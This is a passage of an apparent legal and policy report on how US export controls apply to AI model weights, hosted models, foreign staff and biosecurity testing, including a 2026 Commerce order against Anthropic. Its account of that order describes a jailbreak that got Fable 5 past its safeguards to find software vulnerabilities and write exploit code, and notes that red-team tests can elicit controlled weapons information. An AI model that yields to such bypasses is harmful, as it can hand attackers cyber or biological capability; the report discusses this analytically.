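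For biology, the main entry is 1C351, which lists pathogens and toxins. According to Florida International University's *ECCN 1C351*, the entry covers isolated live cultures and isolated or extracted toxins, including small quantities and weakened strains that the select-agent lists leave out. Entry 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms. BIS amended it in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) to clarify its scope.

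Most of these controls come from the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their rules on chemical and biological items, according to a December 2023 Federal Register notice. Changes tend to be very specific. In December 2024, another notice gave a single toxin its own line in 1C351, which required renumbering the later lines and correcting references elsewhere. Such a precise list works much better for organisms and substances with agreed names than for a model that has learned a little about hundreds of them.

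Weights are not a culture, a toxin or a piece of DNA, so they do not fit either entry. Two related entries do cover information. ECCN 1E001 includes technology for developing or producing the listed pathogens and toxins, and 1E351 covers technology for disposing of them. An unpublished method for producing a listed toxin could easily fall under 1E001. A table showing how mutations affect a viral protein is harder to classify, because it may help researchers understand a virus without being "required" to produce it.

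ECCN 2D352 covers software designed for certain machines that make or assemble DNA, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. A biology model that proposes new sequences does something similar, but the entry doesn't cover it unless it was designed for those machines. The regulations also define software as programs, or instructions for a computer, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. BIS classed weights as technology rather than software when it wrote 4E091.

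One day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took another approach to biological AI. Its *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) placed new controls on advanced flow cytometers, which measure many characteristics of individual cells, and on mass spectrometers designed to study whole proteins. BIS worried that other countries could use these instruments to produce large, high-quality datasets and train AI for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons. It expected the controls to require about 1,170 extra licences a year.

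This rule covers the instruments (ECCN 3A069) and the technology for developing or producing them (3E069), but not the data they produce or models trained on those data. Under this rule, a laboratory may need a licence to ship a cytometer to China but not to email a million measurements from it. Instruments are much easier to control than data because customs officers can find them in a crate, but controlling them does not restrict datasets that already exist.

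### Military and nuclear technology

The State Department runs stricter rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Among other things, they control "technical data", which includes information required to design, develop, produce or operate a listed weapon. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a legal commentary, argues that files associated with a model may be technical data if a developer specially designed or adapted the AI system for a listed weapon. On that view, weights trained to guide a particular missile could be controlled because of their purpose, even if every training image was public.

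Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of general-purpose models from four leading American developers. The Law Reform Institute, working with a former ITAR analyst, asked them straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were right, so the test doesn't show how useful the information would be.

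The most important rules for civil nuclear technology are the Energy Department's regulations in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans need the Energy Secretary's authorisation to help produce special nuclear material abroad, even indirectly. Part 810 applies this requirement to unclassified technology and assistance for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing, among other activities. It gives a standing authorisation for much ordinary work with listed countries, but requires specific permission for other countries and for the most sensitive technology. Publicly available information is exempt.

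Part 810 defines assistance to include instruction, working knowledge and consulting services, which fits a long conversation with a hosted model better than anything in the EAR's definition of technology. If a foreign reactor engineer spent a week solving design problems with Model B, the developer might have provided assistance without sending any files. But the rules were written for people who know whom they are advising, and the developer could reasonably object that it did not know the conversation was taking place.

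BIS also has its own nuclear entries for dual-use goods. One, reproduced in *Classification Details*, covers technology for using certain materials and equipment and lists nuclear non-proliferation as a reason for control.

### Whether control passes from data to weights

If a company trains a model only on documents that fall under ECCN 1E001, the EAR does not automatically give the weights the same classification. Nuclear classifiers can carry a document's markings over to information "generated in new form", but export rules classify each item by what it is.

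The EAR's rules on foreign-made products support this reading. They cover a product made with American technology or equipment only if it also meets other conditions, which often include matching a particular list entry. Under the Diffusion Rule, for example, training on American chips brought foreign weights under the EAR only if the weights also fell within 4E091. If control passed automatically from everything used to make a product, BIS would not need such detailed rules.

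The best argument on the other side is that technology still counts as technology whatever form it takes. If a user can get a complete controlled procedure out of the weights, the weights contain that procedure much as a compressed document does, and sending them abroad should require the same licence as sending the procedure itself. But this argument depends on what people can extract, so it does not cover a model that retained nothing useful from the controlled documents.

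The list already controls some collections of numbers because of what they let a machine do. *Classification Details*, a copy of another technology entry, refers to 1E002.g, which covers "parametric technical databases" specially designed to enable equipment to perform certain functions. Weights for a listed instrument might fit a similar entry. But a general model is not specially designed for any such equipment, so this precedent is useful only for narrow models.

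No public guidance from BIS or the State Department appears to settle whether training on controlled data makes a model's weights controlled too. Just Security reported that neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, a closely related problem. BIS's decision to write 4E091 suggests that it did not think existing entries covered general models, but this is weak evidence about a model from which someone can extract listed technology. The rule on machine-written training text shows that BIS can tie control to training when it wants to, though that rule carried over the number of operations used, not the text's subject matter.

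### Applying the lists to the three models

Export lists add little to the protection of Model A. The EAR exclude items that other agencies exclusively control, so Restricted Data falls under the Atomic Energy Act. ECCN 4E091 would not have helped either. Suppose the laboratory fine-tuned a published Llama model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of secret reports. The extra training would take 4.2 × 10^20 operations, about one sixty-thousandth of the 2.5 × 10^25 that the entry allowed. If the laboratory used only unclassified reactor technology, it would need to check Part 810 before sharing the weights abroad.

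Model B's weights were on the list until November 2026 if its developer had trained it with at least 10^26 operations and no exemption applied. Now they are probably EAR99, unless someone shows that they contain listed technology. The developer could send them to most countries without a licence, but not to a prohibited user or to someone it knew was working on nuclear weapons. The model's answers are a separate risk. Just Security argues that a company that hosts a model is probably the exporter of any controlled information the model gives to a foreign user, even if the user tricked the model into answering.

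Model C was far too small for 4E091. Its status depends on the university's measurements and on whether anyone could use the weights to recover information required to develop or produce a listed pathogen. If nobody could, the weights are probably EAR99 too, however worrying their predictions might be. If someone could, the university might need a licence before sending them to a foreign laboratory, and its foreign students and its plan to publish raise further questions under separate rules. The university can ask BIS for an official classification first, but BIS has no published test for what a set of weights contains.

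## Foreign staff and the deemed-export rule

A university that needs a licence to send Model C's weights to a laboratory in Brazil may also need one before a Brazilian student opens the file on campus. Export law treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports, called deemed exports. This rule affects AI developers more than most employers because many of the people who build and test models are foreign citizens.

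### Who is foreign, and from where

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code (the text that programmers write) to a foreign person in the United States is an export for the purposes of the EAR. This rule does not cover object code (the version that a computer runs). A covered release counts as an export to the person's own country, so it needs a licence whenever sending the same information there would. Congress put the same idea into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR.

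US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, and neither are protected individuals, such as refugees and people granted asylum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* confirms that the rule does not apply to someone born in Beijing who has since become an American citizen or permanent resident. Someone who has only a work or student visa is still a foreign person.

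People often have ties to several countries, but an older version of the rule, which the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces, referred vaguely to a person's "home country or countries". In 2005 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered using the country of birth, but dropped the idea the next year. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) wrote into the regulations the existing policy that only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts.

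ITAR is much stricter than the EAR. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, a disclosure to a foreign person is an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Someone who gave up Iranian citizenship twenty years ago and became Canadian is treated as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR.

Neither approach measures loyalty very well. The EAR can treat a person as Canadian as soon as they gain permanent residency in Canada, even if they keep close ties elsewhere, while ITAR still counts citizenships a person has given up. Employers also find it hard to verify permanent residency outside the United States. Commenters raised this problem with the 2015 draft rule, and in the final version BIS agreed but deferred a solution.

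### What counts as a release

Before 2016 the regulations listed visual inspection of American equipment and facilities among the ways to release technology. Under the 2016 rule, an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology. BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. So no release occurs if a foreign engineer has permission to open the folder holding a model's weights but never opens it.

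The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to the weights themselves is probably a release, because the weights and architecture together are the whole working model. Even if nobody learns anything by looking at billions of numbers, the rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, and BIS kept those words in 2016 because it regards releases as only one kind of transfer. Giving a foreign colleague a copy is therefore probably a deemed export, provided that the weights are controlled technology.

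The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which weights resemble because a machine runs them and no human can read them. If the law treated weights as object code, a foreign employee could keep a copy in California without a licence, although emailing it abroad would still be an export. BIS blocked this argument for the largest models when it classed their weights as technology in ECCN 4E091, but that entry is gone, so a developer could try the argument again. It seems weak for a model like Model C, because object code is a form of software, meaning instructions to a computer, and regulators would control Model C's weights for the laboratory knowledge that someone can get out of them.

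Two further provisions matter for anyone who stores weights on a shared server. First, being able to access a file does not count as a release if the file is unclassified, is end-to-end encrypted to the required standard, and is not stored in an embargoed country. Second, the person who uses a password to open controlled technology is the one who releases it, even to themselves. BIS wrote this provision partly so that the victim of a hack would not be liable for the theft. It does not require knowledge, so a student who opens the weights with a colleague's login could break the law without realising they were controlled. The colleague would be liable for sharing the login only if they knew it would lead to an unlicensed release.

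According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS advised in 2011 that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data.

### Hiring

According to the National Science Foundation, students on temporary visas have for years earned more than half of US doctorates in computer science. Many then join AI companies, and all of them are foreign persons until they become permanent residents.

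The deemed-export rule first comes up when a company applies for a foreign worker's visa. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes a section of the I-129 form in which an employer sponsoring certain kinds of worker must certify whether the job will require a licence to release controlled technology. Upadhyay (2026) warns in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that technology companies often overlook the rule and can no longer treat export compliance as separate from immigration. An employer can't answer the form honestly without knowing how to classify its technology, and there is no official test for classifying model weights. Student visas don't involve the I-129, so a university may take on a doctoral student without anyone having asked whether a licence is needed.

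Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* points out that most university research raises no difficulty under the deemed-export rule because it doesn't use controlled technology. A project like Model C might raise difficulties.

### The employee exemption in the 2025 weights rule

Because ECCN 4E091 applied to every destination, an American laboratory would have needed permission or an exception for each foreign engineer, including Canadians, with access to covered weights. BIS avoided this by exempting deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the favoured countries, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Under the regulations, that term covers people employed for at least a year and some long-term contractors who work full time under the company's direction.

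The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered, not on the worker's nationality. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) lists the favoured countries, which included France but not India. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a French company was therefore exempt, but a French engineer working in California for an Indian company was not.

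BIS most likely made the exemption because American laboratories could not have kept running without it. The exemption also fits the rule's concern with where copies are stored, since a copy that an employee uses inside the company's own systems stays there. But it fit poorly with the rest of the policy, because a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could handle weights that BIS would presumptively have refused to license to a company in Poland, a NATO ally.

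The exemption did not cover interns or visiting researchers on short stays, and it is doubtful whether it covered doctoral students, who may not be employees. It also did not let anyone carry weights abroad, because that is an actual export. In the eCFR text, the exemption applied only to ECCN 4E091, so it did not cover regular staff working with technology controlled under the older biological entries.

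### Ten people and Model C

Suppose that ten people work on Model C and that the fundamental-research exclusion does not apply, perhaps because a sponsor has the right to block publication. Suppose also that some of the project's material contains technology for producing a listed pathogen, which falls under ECCN 1E001. The EAR require no licence to send certain biological technology to Australia Group members, which include Britain, Germany, Canada and India but not Brazil or China.

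| Team member | Country that counts under the EAR | Licence needed under the EAR? | Countries that count under ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two American citizens | None | No | None |
| Permanent resident born in China | None | No | None |
| Venezuelan with asylum | None | No | None |
| British postdoctoral researcher | Britain | No | Britain |
| German engineer | Germany | No | Germany |
| Indian doctoral student | India | No | India |
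| Canadian who was once an Iranian citizen | Canada | No | Canada and Iran |
| Brazilian doctoral student | Brazil | Yes | Brazil |
| Chinese doctoral student | China | Yes | China |

Only two of the ten need a licence, and only for material that contains the listed technology. The university has to work out separately whether the training data, the weights and the test results contain it.

Probably only some of the training data are restricted. The two students should not see an unpublished method for producing the pathogen, but all ten people can probably read a table of how mutations change a protein.

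The rule is harder to apply to the weights, because the result depends on whether anyone can recover the method from them. If someone can, the university needs a licence to give either student a copy. It might instead let the students query the model through an interface that hides the weights, but any output that repeated the method would itself be a release.

The test results are the easiest to overlook. If a tester gets the model to produce the method, the test log contains the method and is now controlled, even if it is in a shared folder that the whole group reads daily.

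Getting a licence can take a month or more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the application includes a letter of explanation, a résumé and a description of the specific end use, and one application can list several people. BIS's policy is to approve such applications, with conditions, if its licensing policy for the technology allows it. The Brazilian student may therefore have a better chance than the Chinese student, for reasons unrelated to them as individuals. Until the licence arrives, the university can keep the material encrypted and withhold the keys, and the students can work on the parts of the project that contain nothing listed.

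If the university publishes the weights, they are no longer subject to the EAR, and both students can download them like anyone else. The unpublished production method and the test log stay controlled, so the Chinese student could run Model C on a laptop but could not read the group's own report on what it can do. Publication also does not excuse an earlier unlicensed release.

If the project concerns an agent modified for military purposes, ITAR applies instead, and all six foreign members would need State Department authorisation, including the British and German researchers. Past Iranian citizenship would count against the Canadian, since American policy is to refuse arms-related exports to Iran.

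### When a safety test needs a licence

The log in the shared folder is a small example of a problem AI companies face whenever they test a model for biological danger. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that such tests can break export law, even when an American company runs them in good faith and entirely inside the United States.

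Testers ask a model to plan stages of a weapons project, test its knowledge, try to get around its safeguards, and record what works. The prompts, the model's answers and the final report may each contain controlled information and be handled by several people. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and companies also bring in outside evaluators who employ foreign staff. A model trained only on public text, like Model B, can raise the same problem.

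Bloomfield and colleagues write that a licence takes a month or more, while a company allows only a few weeks for testing before a release. They expect companies to delay the release, limit the tests to Americans or take the legal risk. They name no company that officials have punished for testing, so their evidence shows legal risk but not enforcement.

They also describe ways to comply that narrow the problem. Under the EAR, a company may need no licence for colleagues from Australia Group countries, which covers most of the nationalities they mention, including Canadians, Britons and EU citizens. The GOV exception covers some work with foreign government agencies on biodefence and counterproliferation. For everyone else, BIS can issue a licence that lasts several years and allows repeated disclosures to named people, so a company that plans ahead doesn't have to apply before each test.

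ITAR is the bigger obstacle. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. A company must either share such information only with American citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals, or get authorisation from the State Department, which can be valid for several years. A test of whether a model could help someone weaponise anthrax might well fall under ITAR, but most questions about ordinary virology would not.

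The EAR also forbid Americans, wherever they are, to provide without permission a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a good-faith test is plainly not such a service. They are surely right about the purpose of the rule, but BIS has not confirmed their reading, and a cautious lawyer might still advise a researcher to stop.

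On 27 October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. In April 2026 the EAR's list of activities that do not count as exports still did not include such tests. BIS could instead help through guidance or a licence exception.

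Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to publish guidance and then create exemptions limited to approved organisations and to foreigners from low-risk countries, with screening, record-keeping and audits. They want to keep the controls because a developer that may be held responsible for what its public model tells foreigners has a good reason to test the model before releasing it.

### Is the rule worth its cost?

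The argument for the rule is that people can carry knowledge abroad in their heads and on their laptops. Requiring a company to get a licence to send a design to Beijing makes little sense if a visitor can study the design in San Francisco and fly home. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a University of Tennessee professor who had given a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. The case came under the arms export rules, and the offence was the unauthorised exports themselves, so it is better evidence that professors ignore the rules than that students pass secrets on.

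The argument for the deemed-export rule is stronger for weights in one way, because an engineer who leaves with the file has the model and doesn't need to rebuild it from memory at great expense. But taking the file abroad is already an actual export, and usually theft as well. The deemed-export rule adds a check before the engineer gets access, and the value of that check depends on how well it predicts who is dangerous. It doesn't apply to an American employee who plans to sell the weights.

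The main objection to the rule is that it makes foreign researchers harder to hire than equally skilled Americans, so some will go elsewhere. Officials created the Deemed Export Advisory Committee after earlier proposals threatened to discourage universities from employing foreign students on important research. Its members included the chief executive of a large chip-equipment company and a former president of the National Academy of Engineering. In *The Deemed Export Rule In The Era Of Globalization*, a 2007 report to the Commerce Department, the committee concluded that the system no longer served its purpose and needed replacing. It wanted officials to consider where a person had lived and what they had done, as well as their citizenship. In a student paper on the report, Lessard Templin praised the recommendations but wanted them narrowly tailored so that American universities and companies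 could still compete.

BIS already allows something like the committee's approach outside the United States. A foreign company authorised to hold American technology may share it with a permanent employee of a third nationality if, among other conditions, it screens the employee for substantive contacts with embargoed countries, obtains a non-disclosure agreement and keeps the records for at least five years. An American company can't use this provision for staff at home. A British laboratory might therefore be able to clear a Brazilian biologist through its own checks while an American one waited for a licence for the same person. The difference serves no obvious security purpose.

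Nuclear law presumes that nobody may see Restricted Data, so it doesn't sort people by nationality alone. Even an American citizen needs a clearance to work on Model A, but could open Model C's weights with no check. A clearance investigation examines the individual, so it is a better guide to trustworthiness than nationality. But it is slow, and clearances are generally open only to citizens, so six of the ten people on the Model C team would probably have to leave the project, along with the permanent resident and the Venezuelan with asylum.

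## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and access to hosted models

Officials wrote the deemed-export rule for people who handle technology at work, such as engineers and doctoral students. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied that rule and the ordinary export rules to two hosted AI models whose customers never received the weights. The order lasted 18 days and no court ruled on it, so it is still unsettled whether a foreigner who queries a hosted model receives an export.

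### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

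At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence to export either model or release it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

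More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. On 26 June he lifted some of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second Commerce Department letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

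A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company also published four commitments. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would quickly report serious ways to bypass those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help to develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It is unclear to what extent they were conditions for lifting the licence requirement, though Lutnick had mentioned a commitment to work with officials on standards and releases in his second letter.

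### How dangerous was the bypass?

Both sides' accounts start with a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found the jailbreak and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lutnick himself said he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models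 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

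These tests are more specific than anything the government published, but they come from an interested party and cover less than officials were asking about. They suggest that this jailbreak gave an attacker very little, but they don't show that the next one would be as harmless. Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities. If officials took the Amazon report as a sign that the safeguards would fail, they had reason to worry about everything Mythos 5 could do.

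That reasoning applies to any very capable hosted model, yet Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, so some critics saw the order as further punishment. Others thought the company had invited it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

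Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view, the original safeguards were already good when Lutnick sent the first letter.

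Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the same centre.

### The powers cited in the letter

BIS uses "is informed" letters to tell one company that particular transactions now need a licence. A letter takes effect immediately, with no public rule or comment period. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about selling some of its products to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Anthropic letter covered every foreigner. Such letters usually concern specific trading partners and often precede a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

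Such a letter still needs a legal ground, and Lutnick cited two. The first was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. But it says the firm knows of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

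The government's best argument for restricting more than Chinese customers is probably the risk of diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer could easily evade a narrower ban by signing up under a false name in Toronto. But the letter did not restrict American customers, so the officer could do the same from Ohio.

Lutnick's second ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. That provision fits a worldwide order better, since it concerns the technology more than the customer. But four members of the House, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had first followed the interagency and public-notice process they believed the Act required.

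Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because an "is informed" letter is different from a licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments review. This explains why BIS can send a letter quickly, but not how officials had identified Fable 5 as an emerging technology. If the Act requires a process for that identification, officials would still have to follow it when imposing the control by letter.

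Mayer Brown raises a further problem with calling the models "technology". The Act defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter named no item for which Fable 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters did not have AI models in mind.

The government had other options, though none was clearly better. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services for Russia, but the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", a limit connected with free speech. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have published an entry in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then have known which abilities worried the government, whereas the letter went only to Anthropic and gave no details.

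### What the user receives

Suppose an accountant in Paris asks Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet. The question goes to a server in the United States, which runs the model and sends back an answer. This is an export only if something the law controls reached the accountant. That could be the weights, the answer, or access to the model.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave the server, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not the accountant. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce lifted this part of the order for Mythos 5 within two weeks, even though it had the firmest legal basis, and kept restricting most foreign customers, where the legal basis was weakest.

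The answer would be different if the server were in Ireland. A developer that copies its weights to a foreign data centre has sent them abroad, even if customers there see only the model's output. BIS could then presumably make a licence for the copy conditional on who may use it, without having to argue that using the model is itself an export.

The second possibility is that particular answers are the technology. Rozenshtein thinks an answer is arguably technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain equipment or software for cyber-attacks. Such an answer is clearly released, since the user receives it. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter did not rely on this theory. Lutnick restricted two named models, specified no controlled items that their answers might help with, and covered answers that did not yet exist.

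An answer to an accountant about a spreadsheet is not technology for anything on the control list. To cut off the accountant on this theory, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so blocking everyone was the only safe course. That argument would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. It would be fairly strong if the filters usually failed, and weak if the only known failure produced answers that other public models would also give.

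The broadest theory is that access alone is an export, regardless of what the user asks the model. BIS had taken the opposite view for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside the rules if the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a release must reveal the technology, and someone who reads an answer from Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its architecture.

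Commerce could respond that access lets a foreign laboratory distil the model and so acquire many of its abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this, so dismissing the risk in court would be awkward for the company.

The essay answers by comparing access to a hosted model with object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code from what counts as a release, even though a skilled engineer can, slowly and with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. The essay argues that access likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

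The comparison fits a foreign student in Boston better than the accountant in Paris, because sending object code overseas is still an export. A simpler objection to the distillation argument is that it justifies too little. Even the very small distillation datasets that Bengio and colleagues describe had about 1,000 examples, so the argument would justify limits on bulk querying, and perhaps a ban on customers that a developer has caught distilling, but hardly a ban on one person's question about a spreadsheet.

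It is unclear whether the letter covered ordinary use. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that Lutnick defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country and did not specify whether remote use counted. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have kept its customers connected. But the company risked criminal charges if that reading was wrong, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* describes. The second letter also suggests that Commerce meant to restrict use, since it specifically exempted the foreign employees of approved customers.

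In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) expects the distinction between exporting a technology and providing access to it to keep eroding. If a foreign military can get the same help from a hosted model as from a copy of the weights, the location of the weights may not matter much to national security. This is a good reason for Congress to write a law about access, but a weaker reason to read access restrictions into rules that BIS had long interpreted as not covering it.

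### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the company's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

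Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. Like the *Progressive* case in 1979, the dispute ended before higher courts could settle the law. A dispute over another "is informed" letter could easily end the same way, because a company that depends on BIS for future licences has good reason to negotiate. HSF Kramer tells businesses that cooperation may produce faster and better results than litigation.

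### The Remote Access Security Act

The House had passed a bill on remote access months before the letter. The Remote Access Security Act passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips through the cloud because they cannot buy them.

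Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. When the Senate version appeared, the Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) likewise said that the current Act does not "explicitly" address remote access. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The two versions would have very different effects on hosted models.

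| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person's | That of people and organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Access to what | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Through what | Any network connection, including the internet | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Would it cover a hosted model? | Probably | No |

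IAPS wants the Senate bill to cover managed platforms on which customers can train models, but to stay limited to listed items. No entry has listed general AI models since BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November, so the Senate bill would not cover Fable 5 even if it included those platforms. The House bill could give BIS clear authority to do what it did in June, and IAPS warns Congress to set the limits of that authority carefully.

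The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence act. BIS's November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies addresses rented chips without having to claim that remote use is an export. It controls the sale of a physical object because of how the buyer will use it. This approach is hard to apply to a hosted model, because the developer may never ship anything.

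### Review by request, and the bills in Congress

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. Developers that have seen Anthropic's models go offline for 18 days may not feel free to refuse.

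In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the government's framework for these reviews a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details. Keeping the test questions secret may be sensible, but it is hard to see why a developer should not know whether its model needs testing.

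Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

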